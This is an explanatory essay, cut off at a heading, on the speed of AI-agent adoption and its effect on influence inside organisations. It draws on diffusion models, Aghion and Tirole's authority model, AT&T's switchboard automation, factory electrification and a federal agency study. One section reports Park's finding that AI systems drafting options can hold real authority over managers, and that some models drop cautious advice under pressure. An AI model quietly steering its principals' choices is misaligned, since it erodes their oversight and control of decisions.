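# How fast organisations adopt AI agents, and how this changes influence inside institutions

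## Adoption, its speed, and influence: definitions and two simple models

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as files, programs or websites, with limited human input. Software developers began using agents in large numbers in the first half of 2025. Some other organisations followed within months, but others have hardly adopted agents at all. Some firms already use agents for a large share of their work, while others pay for licences that few employees use.

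How fast an organisation adopts a technology matters to the people inside it, because new tools change who has the relevant information, who drafts proposals and who merely signs them. These changes shift influence, meaning the ability to alter what an institution decides or does, with or without the official right to decide. Economists have studied diffusion (the spread of a technology across organisations, or across the people and units inside one) since the 1950s, and have separate theories about who really decides inside a firm. A simple model from each field shows why the speed of adoption and the distribution of influence are connected.

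### What an AI agent does

Definitions of AI agents differ somewhat. The OECD's explainer *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy, and reserves the term "agentic AI" for several agents that work together over longer periods. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test that could be applied to products on sale. To enter its catalogue of 30 agents, a system had to accept a broad goal and work with little supervision, reliably making at least three tool calls of its own along the way. It also had to cope with loosely worded instructions and have write access to a computer, so that it could change things there.

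The clearest difference between an agent and a chatbot is that the agent has write access, so it can change records and send messages itself. A finance assistant using a chatbot to chase unpaid invoices looks up the overdue accounts herself, pastes in the details, gets back a reminder letter and sends it. With an agent, she types one instruction to find every invoice more than thirty days late and chase it. The agent searches the ledger, compares the open invoices with the bank records, drops two customers who paid yesterday, writes to the rest and logs what it sent. She can correct a wrong name in the chatbot's letter before sending it, but the agent will already have sent its letter to the customer.

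AI agents run in a loop, which *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes for agents that write software. The program around the AI model sends it the task. The model returns a response, often with a request to use a tool. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the record of the exchange and sends the whole record back to the model. The loop repeats until the model's response marks the task as complete. The program can pause for a person's permission before any sensitive step. This setting is adjustable, so one user may approve every action by hand while another user of the same product lets everything through and looks at the finished result.

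### Four meanings of "adoption"

An organisation can "adopt" agents in at least four senses: its staff have access to them, its staff use them regularly, some of its work passes through them, or it has handed decisions to them. A hypothetical insurer with 1,000 employees shows how much the level of adoption can depend on which sense is used.

| Meaning of adoption | What one would count | Invented insurer |
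|---|---|---|
| Access | Employees with a licence | 90% |
| Regular use | Employees who use an agent every week | 25% |
| Share of work | Claims files that pass through an agent | 6% |
| Decisions handed over | Claims that an agent settles without a person's approval | 0.1% |

The insurer would count as having adopted AI agents in a survey or a press release, yet almost nothing has changed for a customer whose claim it has refused, or for the claims handler who refused it. The four measures also don't have to rise in order. A retailer where only five people have ever used an agent, but where that agent settles every refund under fifty dollars, would score near zero on access and high on decisions handed over.

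Real data rarely cover more than one or two of these meanings. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 software projects for the files and labels that agents leave behind. A single trace shows only that somebody used an agent at least once, so they had to measure the extent of use separately. For the share of work, researchers often count output tokens, the units of text that an AI model produces. Virtualization Review's *Codex Study Points to Work's Agentic AI Future with Some Surprises* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI's agent, Codex, accounted for 63.3 per cent of the output tokens that organisational customers generated across Codex and ChatGPT. This figure does not measure Codex's share of their work, because it leaves out everything people did without OpenAI's products, and because an agent that loops through a task dozens of times produces much more text than a chatbot that answers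 once.

Token counts are better for comparing depth of use, meaning how much of an adopter's work goes through the technology. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports that the tenth of firms with the heaviest use generate 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January 2026. All of these firms are adopters in the first two senses, but the gap in their depth of use is growing.

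Evidence is scarcest on the decisions handed over to agents. The closest evidence comes from coding. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports a finding by the AI company Anthropic that new users of its agent Claude Code let about 20 per cent of sessions run with every action approved automatically, and that more experienced users do so more often. Even this is a narrow kind of decision, because a programmer who stops checking each command has still chosen what to build.

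### The S-curve, and why a short lag can open a wide gap

Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up, and slows again as it nears a ceiling. On a graph this gives an S-shape, which economists commonly describe with the logistic function:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here P(t) is the share that has adopted by time t, K is the ceiling, t₀ is the date at which adoption reaches half the ceiling, and r is the growth rate. At any moment, adoption grows at a rate proportional to the product of the share that has already adopted and the remaining gap to the ceiling. Adoption reaches 10 per cent of the ceiling when r(t − t₀) = −ln 9 and 90 per cent when r(t − t₀) = ln 9, so going from 10 to 90 per cent takes 2 ln 9 / r, or about 4.39/r years.

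Griliches (1957) brought the curve into economics with *Hybrid Corn*, which fitted it to the share of American corn acreage that farmers planted with hybrid seed. This reduced the data for each district to a start date, a speed and a ceiling. Sutch, in *Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, calls the study a classic that every graduate programme teaches. Griliches's dissertation of the same year and title defines the start as the date when adoption reached 10 per cent of its ceiling. It puts Iowa's start at about 1936, with a growth rate of 1.02 and a ceiling of 100 per cent, and Alabama's at around 1948, with a growth rate of 0.51 and a ceiling of 80 per cent. By the formula, Alabama needed more than eight years to get from a tenth to nine tenths of its ceiling. Iowa needed a little over four, so it had nearly reached its ceiling before Alabama started.

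Southern farmers adopted hybrid corn late in part because good seed for their region hardly existed before the mid-1940s. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and seed companies went first to the places with the most customers. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) therefore warned against attributing the delay to farmers' caution. Once seed was on sale, the speed of adoption depended largely on profit. Hybrids yielded roughly 15 to 20 per cent more almost everywhere, which meant more extra bushels on land that was already productive, and the farmers with the best corn land switched fastest. Almost nobody planted a whole farm with hybrid seed at first, so the share of farmers who had tried it was higher than the share of acreage planted with it. Similarly, the share of office workers who have access to AI agents, or use them regularly, can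 be higher than the share of work done with them.

Applying this curve to AI agents requires caution. Griliches treated it as a "summary device", called the choice of formula somewhat arbitrary, and estimated each ceiling by trying values until the plotted points fell on a straight line. He could do that because adoption was nearly complete in most of the states. Early in a diffusion, the points look much the same whether the ceiling will be 30 or 100 per cent. He later acknowledged that time in his logistic was "essentially exogenous", meaning that the curve rises as years pass but doesn't explain why. He was also trying to explain differences between states. He found that education and social standing did little to account for those differences, but allowed that they might affect which individuals adopt first, which is a large part of the question inside an institution.

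Suppose, as an illustration, that two groups follow the same curve to the same ceiling of 100 per cent, but one starts d years later. The gap between them is widest halfway between their midpoints, where it equals tanh(rd/4). (tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows.) If the lag is two years, the size of the widest gap depends only on r, the speed of diffusion.

| Years from 10% to 90% | Growth rate r | Leaders at the widest point | Followers | Gap in percentage points |
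|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 | 55% | 45% | 11 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 75% | 25% | 50 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 90% | 10% | 80 |

Suppose one department starts adopting AI agents two years after another, and both eventually reach the same level of adoption. If diffusion takes twenty years, the later department is never far behind. If it takes four, at one point three quarters of the earlier department has adopted agents, compared with one quarter of the later one.

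Faster diffusion does not increase the total disadvantage, however. The gap summed over all years is the same in every row of the table, equivalent to two years of full adoption. When diffusion is faster, the gap is larger at its peak but lasts for less time. It stays above 5 points for about 17 years with a twenty-year diffusion, and for about 7 with a four-year diffusion. Whether the shorter, larger gap affects influence more depends on what is decided while it is open. If the early group uses those years to write the rules for everyone else, choose the supplier or take over the other group's tasks, its advantage can outlast the gap. Otherwise, the late group catches up and little of the advantage remains. The model does not show which of these will happen, and it assumes that both groups share a growth rate and a ceiling, which real groups seldom do.

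### Formal and real authority

A head of department who must approve every contract has the official right to decide. If she has no time to read the contracts, the person who drafts them decides in practice. Aghion and Tirole (1997) model this situation in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They call the right to decide formal authority, and effective control over the decision real authority.

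In the model, a superior and a subordinate face several possible projects that look identical until somebody investigates. At least one is bad enough that neither person wants to choose at random. The superior learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate learns it with probability e. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposes. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because on average it is better for her than doing nothing. If neither is informed, they don't undertake any project. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e.

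In this example, a subordinate gets his way when he is informed and his superior is not. If she is informed 60 per cent of the time and he is informed 50 per cent of the time, this happens in 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 of cases. If she is informed only 20 per cent of the time and he is informed 90 per cent of the time, his share rises to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The organisation chart is the same in both cases, and she approves every project that goes ahead.

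The superior may not mind this loss of control. Suppose that her subordinate's favourite project is worth to her, on average, a fraction α of what her own favourite would be. If we ignore the cost of investigating, her expected payoff is 0.6 + 0.2α in the first case and 0.2 + 0.72α in the second, so the second is better for her once α exceeds about 0.77. The pair also ends up with no project less often in the second case, 8 per cent of the time rather than 20. A superior who trusts her subordinate's aims can therefore lose most of her control and be better off, which is one reason to doubt that managers will always resist such a shift.

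The two probabilities also affect each other. The superior has less reason to investigate when her subordinate knows more and his aims are closer to hers, and he gains more from finding things out when she interferes less. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency also work in the subordinate's favour. A superior with many subordinates can investigate each proposal less, and one with a short deadline checks only briefly or not at all. Agents that produce proposals faster than anyone can read them could plausibly create both overload and urgency.

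Agents can move influence up or down within an organisation, depending on who gets them first. In the first pair, E is 0.6 and e is 0.5. If the subordinate gets an agent first and is now informed 90 per cent of the time, his real authority rises from 0.20 to 0.36. If the superior gets one first and is informed 90 per cent of the time, his real authority falls to 0.05. The lag before the other person adopts determines how long the imbalance lasts. Economists who model the firm as a knowledge hierarchy, in which workers pass the problems they cannot solve up to managers, have found that older kinds of software could also move influence in either direction.

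Aghion and Tirole also describe an intermediate arrangement called contingent delegation. The subordinate starts work without prior approval, and the superior can stop him afterwards, but she loses something by doing so. She therefore overrules him when the damage is large and lets smaller disagreements pass. An employee who lets an agent run and reviews the result at the end of the day is in much the same position. Reversing finished work takes more effort than refusing a proposal, so the employee lets more of it stand.

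### When an AI system drafts the options

So far the subordinate has been a person, with or without an agent. Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, treats the AI system itself as the subordinate in *Behavioural feasible set* (2026). Managers are short of time, and the system gives them candidate actions, a summary of the material and a plausible reason for each choice. Park argues that when the system proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them, it can acquire real authority even though managers still give final approval.

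Park adds a complication to the 1997 model. A superior can normally change a subordinate's incentives or instructions. With a commercial AI system, the supplier's training has already fixed the range of recommendations the system will realistically produce. Park calls this range the behavioural feasible set. The customer can write instructions and the user can rephrase the question, but both only move the answer within that range.

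To test this, he wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with a commercial option and a cautious one that a supplier's training would probably favour. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the plant can either keep producing while monitoring it or halt the line to find the source. He ran each dilemma 50 times in neutral wording and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure, from shareholders, competitors and looming bankruptcy. Two commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, chose the cautious option in every neutral run. Under pressure, the GPT model switched most of its answers to the commercial option in 15 of the 60 combinations of dilemma and pressure, and Claude did so in 1. He also compared versions of a small open model, Llama 3.1, from before and after the training that instils the supplier's values. Among the dilemmas where each version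 leaned towards caution in neutral wording, pressure reversed the majority of answers in 20 of 30 combinations for the untrained version and 5 of 57 for the trained one. When he asked both versions to rank whose interests should come first, the untrained one put shareholders first in 69 per cent of runs and customers first in 8 per cent, compared with 28 and 42 per cent for the trained one.

The experiments are good evidence that such systems have leanings of their own and that a few lines of context often fail to shift them, but weaker evidence about authority. The models were small, and their makers have since built better ones. Park also kept the prompts deliberately simple, so a company with detailed instructions might shift the leanings more. More importantly, no managers took part. In the earlier model, the tests bear on α, the match between what the system recommends and what the organisation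 wants. Whether managers approve recommendations without checking them depends on E, which Park did not measure. A manager can also notice fairly easily that an adviser always recommends halting the line, but would find it harder to notice that an option was left off the list.

Even if an AI system holds real authority in this sense, it is unclear who has gained influence. The subordinate in the 1997 model wanted perks and a career. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a study of how people and AI systems hand tasks to one another, accepts that most current agents arguably have no such hidden agenda, though they can still go wrong in ways their users did not intend. But someone's priorities shape the options an agent presents. Park points to the supplier's. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) points to people much closer to the organisation, those who design and configure the agents.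 It argues that they now hold control that officially belongs to others, and that few people examine what they do. The argument draws on Max Weber's sociology of power and has no measurements behind it, but it identifies a group that an organisation chart would miss.

The customer's choices also affect who gains influence. Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, imagines two manufacturers that spend the same amount on the same AI tools. In one, recommendations go to supervisors, who decide and pass instructions down. In the other, operators on the floor see the recommendations and may act on them or override them. A survey of access and spending would show no difference between the two firms, even though influence would have shifted towards supervisors in the first and towards operators in the second. There is little research on which arrangement firms choose. Of the 120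 papers in Espinal Maya's review, mostly on human-centred industry, 14 dealt directly with who holds authority over decisions.

Real authority was hard to measure even before AI. Aghion and Tirole suggested using questionnaires, checking whom past decisions had benefited, and counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates. They warned that the count can mislead, because subordinates who expect a refusal stop proposing what they want. A low number of refusals may therefore mean either that the superior approves everything or that subordinates have stopped asking.

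## Telephone switchboards and factory motors: adoption that took decades

Iowa's farmers switched to hybrid corn within a few years and hardly had to change how they farmed. The American telephone company AT&T automated its last exchange almost sixty years after its first. Electric motors first drove machines in American factories in about 1883, but did not supply most of the factories' power until around 1919. A major reason for both delays was that much else had to change before the new machines became profitable.

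### How AT&T came to replace its operators

In an early telephone exchange, a caller told an operator whom he wanted to reach, and she plugged a wire into a switchboard to connect the two lines. In 1889, Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine that could do this. He allegedly did so because the local operator, the wife of a competitor, was sending his callers to her husband. Whether or not the story is true, it illustrates how operators could influence businesses they had no authority over by choosing which lines to connect.

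In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) used company archives, newspapers and census records to find out why AT&T automated so late. A few independent telephone companies bought Strowger's automatic switching system early, mainly for rural exchanges where it was hard to staff a switchboard day and night. AT&T tried automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found it neither better nor cheaper than operators. The machines took more than another decade to match operators on speed and accuracy. In 1917 AT&T's headquarters began advising its regional companies to install them in large cities with several exchanges, where its engineers expected to need 70 to 80 per cent fewer operators.

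AT&T customers first dialled their own calls in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial telephones made up 32 per cent of AT&T's network by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940, despite few new installations during the Depression. In 1940 a witness told Congress that machines would take over completely "in a few years". The change took another 38 years, ending in 1978 with an exchange that served an island off California with about 2,000 inhabitants.

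AT&T should have been able to move faster than this, since it had plenty of capital and made its own equipment. It also had a strong reason to automate, because operators made up 65 per cent of the telephone industry's workers in the 1920 census. According to an internal memo of 1930, at the current rate of growth the company would soon need to employ most of the young women in American cities.

### Why the machine could not simply take the operator's place

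Operators did more than connect calls, and AT&T had designed the rest of its business on the assumption that a person would answer.

| Part of the business | With operators | What automatic switching required |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Callers gave the name of an exchange and four digits | Letters on the dial, so that callers could dial the start of the name |
| Equipment | Telephones had no dial | New telephones and new directories |
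| Billing | Operators timed calls and wrote tickets | New ways to monitor calls, and other staff to do it |
| Help | Operators looked up numbers and dealt with faults and emergencies | New information and emergency services |
| Links to other exchanges | Operators passed calls to one another | Switchboards that could connect manual and automatic exchanges |
| Prices | Wages made up most of the costs that varied | New accounts, and regulators' approval for new rates |
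| Customers | Callers spoke to a person | Lessons in dialling, in newspapers, in cinemas and in person |

Feigenbaum and Gross call a task that enters into all of a firm's other activities an integral task, and use a simple model to show why it is hard to automate. Each activity, such as billing, combines a task of its own with the integral task, here switching. Its cost per unit is

g = 1 − (α/2)(γ₀ + γᵢ) − β·m

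Here γ₀ is 1 if the firm has automated switching and 0 if it has not, and γᵢ is defined the same way for the activity's own task. The saving from automating both tasks is α. The last term is a bonus for using the same technology for both tasks, where m is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.2. If people do everything, the cost is 0.80. If the firm automates switching but not billing, it saves 0.15 but loses the bonus of 0.2, so the cost rises to 0.85. If it automates both, the cost falls to 0.50. Whenever β is more than half of α, automating the integral task alone loses money even if the machine is free. Automating everything may still save money, but the firm has to pay for changes in every activity as well as for the switch. A firm in this position may do nothing for years and then change almost everything at once when the machines improve or its market grows.

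The model shows that dependencies between tasks can block automation, but not how much of AT&T's delay they caused. Feigenbaum and Gross did not estimate β, and their evidence that it was large is the long list of changes documented in AT&T's records. The early machines also performed badly, which would have delayed automation even if switching had not depended on other tasks.

### Why large cities came first

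By the 1920s AT&T had a workable routine for converting an exchange to automatic switching, yet small towns waited decades. In large cities, operators had to reach more switchboard positions, learn more exchange names and pass more calls to each other. The number of possible connections among N subscribers is N(N − 1)/2, which is about half a million for 1,000 subscribers and more than a billion for 45,000. If the cost of manual service rises in proportion to possible connections, so does the saving from automating it, and a town with a tenth of a city's subscribers saves about a hundredth as much.

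That formula probably exaggerates. Across the industry, employees per million calls fell from 15.5 in 1902 to 12.0 in 1917, before AT&T began to automate, so manual service cannot have been getting rapidly more expensive everywhere. The evidence on the order in which cities changed is more convincing. Feigenbaum and Gross searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for reports of "cutovers", when local telephones switched to dial, and added a company list of the larger cities. They found 688 cities with a cutover by April 1940. By then, telephone service was at least partly automatic in 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities in their sample, 79 per cent of the next 50, 31 per cent of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7 per cent of the rest. A shortage of young women looking for work did not predict which cities switched first, though it might have been expected to speed up automation.

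AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, and a company with little competition may be in no hurry to automate. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulation encouraged AT&T to buy machines, because it could use the expense to justify higher prices. They add that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate, and Australia from 1912 to 1991. But state-owned postal organisations ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison shows only that the delay was not unique to America. A better reason for doubt is that independent companies automated small rural exchanges early. Their reasons differed from AT&T's, but they show that a small exchange did not always have to wait.

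### Who set the pace, and what happened to the operators

AT&T's headquarters developed and recommended the equipment, but the regional companies decided when to convert each exchange. Headquarters had to persuade the regional managers, many of whom doubted that the machines would be reliable or save money. State regulators also had some say, because they had to approve new prices. The operators, whose work was at stake, seem to have had almost no say. Their union representatives argued against AT&T's executives at congressional hearings, but by 1940 most of the company's telephones already had dials.

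Feigenbaum and Gross measured the effect on the workforce by matching the cutover dates to the full American censuses from 1910 to 1940. Their sample was 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had changed to dial. They compared the change in telephone jobs after a cutover with the change over the same years in cities that still relied on operators. They estimate that a cutover reduced the number of operators by about 36 per cent, though they round this up to nearly half in their text. The fall was about 41 per cent for operators aged 25 or under and 28 per cent for older ones. The remaining operators handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, which needed more experience.

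The number of managers rose slightly while the total workforce shrank, so the number of workers per manager fell by about 13, in a sample where the average was 22. This could mean that the remaining staff had less freedom, but it could also reflect the loss of the long rows of junior operators whom one supervisor used to watch. Job counts cannot show who had more say. The operators' loss of influence over customers is clearer. A caller with a dial could reach a local number without going through anyone, so the kind of influence Strowger supposedly complained about disappeared for local calls.

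### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Factories are a useful comparison because thousands of separate owners decided whether to electrify, many of them in competitive industries. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how American manufacturers moved from steam to electricity. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) adds earlier figures and uses the case to explain why computers took so long to raise productivity.

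| Year | Electric motors' share of the power capacity that drove factory machines |
|---|---|
| End of the 1880s | Under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned long steel shafts that hung from the ceiling. Belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

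The first owners to install electricity mostly replaced the engine with a motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the 1890s, one motor turned the shafting for 1,200 looms. The looms stayed in the same places, and the belts and dirt remained. Owners next gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. But fuel accounted for only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of production, so even the largest savings came to less than 1 per cent of total costs.

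Much larger gains came when manufacturers put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts. They could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled less, and use the space overhead for cranes. New factories could be lighter and have a single storey, because the roof no longer had to carry heavy shafts. In 1901 the engineering professor F. B. Crocker collected manufacturers' reports on electric driving and found that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and workers. These reports were early enthusiasts' impressions, not controlled comparisons, but they suggest a benefit many times larger than the saving on coal. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

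Despite the large benefits, most owners waited until after the First World War. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked. An owner who scrapped a serviceable building lost more than he gained from a better layout, so the new design spread mainly as firms built new plants. Machine makers also had to adapt their products, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their range. Cheap electricity from power companies became widely available only in the 1910s. Devine describes a shoe factory in Maine where an electric motor was still turning the old shafts in 1962.

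For about three decades, while most factories were still using motors in the old way, American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1 per cent a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups. David and Wright see the new factory design and the end of mass immigration from Europe as the two main causes. After mass immigration ended, hourly wages rose 50 to 70 per cent relative to prices, which gave firms more reason to make good use of each worker. The timing alone does not show how much each cause contributed.

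The effect on influence inside factories is less certain. A worker whose machine had its own motor could start it, stop it and often vary its speed without affecting anyone else, and David and Wright argue that this gave individuals more room for judgement. But they also include Henry Ford's assembly line, which allowed managers to speed up the work, in the same change. Workers may therefore have gained control over their machines but lost control over the pace of work, though David and Wright measure neither effect.

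### The productivity J-curve

Electricity is a standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use, that keeps improving and that leads its users to further inventions. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, explain why such technologies can make productivity look worse before it looks better. Firms have to spend heavily on complementary changes, such as new processes and training, but national statistics mostly fail to count this spending as investment.

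Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. If it moves ten of them to redesigning how the work is done, output falls to 90. Official productivity drops by 10 per cent, although the ten are producing something valuable that isn't counted in the statistics. Once the redesign is complete, all 100 return to production and make 115 units. Official productivity is now 15 per cent higher than at the start, but this overstates the improvement, because part of it is a return on the redesign work, which nobody recorded as an input. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs well above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

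Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the error for the United States. Counting these hidden investments raised the level of productivity to 11.3 per cent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above at the end of 2017. Those gaps accumulated over many years. Software accounted for much of the effect, and computer hardware for less. They found a small but growing effect from AI.

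The J-curve means that disappointing statistics a few years into a new technology are weak evidence of either failure or eventual success, because firms go through the same dip whether their redesign is good or a waste of money. David similarly warns that some of the effort put into computers goes into dead ends and that nothing guarantees a recovery. The curve also doesn't predict how long the dip will last, which depends on how quickly organisations can make the complementary changes.

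### Should AI agents take decades too?

Rinehart (2024), in *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies*, applies the telephone case to AI and notes that new technologies often take two or three decades to settle in, because firms have to find new ways of organising around them. People who regard AI as a normal technology expect something similar. The argument from dependencies between tasks applies beyond telephones. A finance assistant who chases unpaid invoices may also know which customers are disputing a bill, warn the sales team about a client in trouble and answer the auditors' questions. If an agent takes over only the reminder letters, the firm has to find another way to do the rest. If the agent sends letters faster than the complaints team can answer the replies, the firm may be worse off, as in the example where automating the switchboard alone raised costs.

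Reorganising around software could in some ways be harder than reorganising a factory. A building eventually wears out, and its owner then has to decide how to replace it. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of a 1990 paper by David, he pointed out that a firm's information systems and procedures do not wear out like this, so nothing forces the firm to replace them. Frequent updates can also make reorganising harder. In his later paper, David argued that constant innovation in personal computers made it hard for offices to settle into efficient routines, and that firms tended to begin with whatever disturbed their organisation least. An agent that changes every few weeks could similarly disrupt the routines of a team that has just learned how to check the agent's work.

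One reason to doubt that agents will take decades to spread is that the earlier delays had physical causes. Factory owners waited for buildings to age, and AT&T had to rewire exchanges and replace telephones. Customers need no new buildings to use agents, and a supplier can deliver an improved version to all of them within weeks. Small organisations also have less reason to wait. AT&T had to install costly equipment in each exchange however few people it served, whereas a firm with five employees can pay for an agent based on usage. Setting up and checking an agent still costs money, but far less than an automatic exchange did.

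Agents may also need fewer complementary changes, because they can work with the files, programs and websites that people already use. AT&T had to teach millions of callers to dial because Strowger's switch could not understand a spoken name, whereas a customer may not need to learn anything when an agent handles a refund. Unlike electric motors, agents can also do some of the reorganising themselves, for instance by writing the code that connects two databases or drafting a new procedure. But managers, lawyers and sometimes regulators still have to decide who will be liable for an agent's mistakes and whether it may see confidential records.

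The ninety years from Strowger's invention to AT&T's last manual exchange are therefore a poor guide to agents. Almost thirty years passed before AT&T thought the machines good enough to recommend, whereas software developers are already using agents in large numbers. Much of the remaining delay was in small towns where a switch did not yet pay for itself. Large cities are a closer match for today's large organisations, and nearly all of them had begun to automate within about twenty years of Norfolk, despite the Depression and the wiring required. Agents don't require that physical work, so large organisations should be able to move faster. A long delay is harder to rule out in work where one task affects many others and mistakes are expensive, because agreeing on a new way to work is slow.

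Adoption records could help show whether dependencies are limiting the use of agents. If so, agents should spread quickly through self-contained tasks, such as sorting incoming documents, and slowly through tasks that many departments rely on, even when agents perform equally well at both. If the obstacle is instead the quality of the agents, use should jump in both kinds of work soon after a better model comes out.

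## Who gained influence when a US federal agency got computers

Census records show how many telephone operators lost their jobs to automatic dialling, but not which of the remaining staff had more influence. In *Changing Patterns or Patterns of Change*, Burkhardt and Brass (1990) measured influence more directly, at a small US federal agency that handled nutrition data and was introducing computers. They asked whether the first employees to use the computers became more influential than their colleagues.

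Burkhardt and Brass surveyed 81 of the agency's 94 employees four times over 15 months, and classed 17 as early adopters. Employees rated one another's influence from 1 to 5 and named the colleagues they had contact with. Such ratings can show that a clerk whose advice everyone takes has influence, even if she is near the bottom of the organisation chart. But they measure reputation, and colleagues can be wrong about who changes decisions.

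### Two ways of being central

Burkhardt and Brass used the contacts to measure how central each employee was in the agency's network. The simpler of their two measures is the share of colleagues who name the employee as a contact. The other, closeness, depends on how many steps the employee needs to reach everyone else through chains of contacts.

In a hypothetical office of six people, Ann deals with Bob, Carol and Dan. Dan also deals with Eve, and Eve deals with Frank. Three of Ann's five colleagues name her as a contact, so she scores 0.6 on the first measure. Dan, named by two, scores 0.4.

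A common way to calculate a person's closeness is to divide the number of colleagues by the total number of steps to reach them all. Ann is one step from Bob, Carol and Dan, two from Eve and three from Frank, which makes eight steps and a closeness of 5/8, or about 0.63. Dan is one step from Ann and Eve and two from each of the others, which also makes eight. He has fewer contacts than Ann but the same closeness, because Eve and Frank can reach the others only through him.

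### What happened to the early adopters

| | Early adopters, start | Early adopters, end | Others, start | Others, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.13 | 2.62 | 2.85 |
| Share of colleagues naming them as a contact | 0.239 | 0.274 | 0.268 | 0.253 |

On a scale from 1 to 5, the early adopters' influence rose by 0.48 points and everyone else's by 0.23. Other changes at the agency in those months could have raised both groups' ratings, so the difference, a modest 0.25 points, is a better estimate of the effect of early adoption.

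Contacts changed in a similar way. Early adopters started with slightly fewer than the others and ended with slightly more. If each employee had 80 colleagues in the survey, the average early adopter would have gone from being a contact of about 19 of them to about 22, while the average for the others would have fallen from about 21 to 20.

Burkhardt and Brass found no significant difference in closeness between the groups. This may be weak evidence about the early adopters, because extra contacts barely change closeness in an office where people already have so many. If everyone who didn't name an early adopter was two steps away from him, a 15 per cent increase in his contacts would have raised his closeness by only 2 per cent, from 0.568 to 0.579.

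There were only 17 early adopters, so a few people could have produced much of the result. If four of them had each gained one point more than their colleagues, that would account for nearly the whole difference in influence. But each person's score was based on other people's ratings, so an early adopter's own enthusiasm was less likely to inflate it.

A more serious problem is that nobody assigned the computers at random. The two groups started with almost the same influence, so the early adopters probably didn't go first because they were already powerful. But they may have been more ambitious, or already gaining influence for other reasons. The same colleagues also reported both who their contacts were and who was influential. Someone who had just got help with the computer might name the helper as a contact and, out of gratitude, also rate him as influential.

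Burkhardt and Brass used cross-lagged correlations, which compare answers from different survey rounds, to test whether adoption or influence came first. If adoption leads to influence, early use should predict later influence better than early influence predicts later use. The results were mixed, and even clear results would not have ruled out that something else, such as ambition, caused both. The study is fairly good evidence that early adopters gained influence at this agency, but weaker evidence that the computers were the reason.

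### Why the people who can answer questions gain influence

Computers could plausibly have been the reason. When a new system replaces a familiar procedure, experienced staff can no longer tell why a record has disappeared or whether a total is right, so they ask whoever can. That person also learns what other people are working on, and may start to influence how they do it.

*A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) sets out this idea for departments. It proposes that a department's power depends on how well it copes with uncertainty, how hard it would be to replace, and how much the rest of the organisation's work depends on it. The paper calls the last of these centrality, but it differs from the network measures above. The combination of all three gives a department control over things other departments need.

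The same reasoning applies to individuals. Suppose only one analyst can get reliable reports out of a new database, and the budget team needs a report every Friday. She can resolve a problem that other people can't, nobody can stand in for her, and the team's work stops without her. If a colleague learns to produce the reports, the budget team can go to him instead, and the analyst loses influence without becoming worse at her job. She also loses it if the team stops needing the reports.

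In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, Hickson traces the idea to a textbook footnote about a forthcoming book by the French sociologist Michel Crozier, which suggested that power goes to people who control areas of uncertainty. Hickson's team tested their version in small breweries and then in packaging factories, which they chose because every site had the same easily understood departments. He reports that the results were clear, and he thought the theory became popular because it expressed something "intuitively obvious" in a form people could use.

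Evidence from other workplaces is more mixed. *The Strategic Contingencies Theory of Power* (Saunders, 1990) tested a modified version of that theory using questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities. In this version, coping with uncertainty and being hard to replace give a department power to the extent that it controls something others depend on. The answers supported this only partially.

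The theory also fits Aghion and Tirole's model. A new computer system can suddenly leave a senior manager less informed, because she no longer understands how her staff produce the figures. Real authority then passes to someone who does.

### When adoption changes the order, and when it reinforces it

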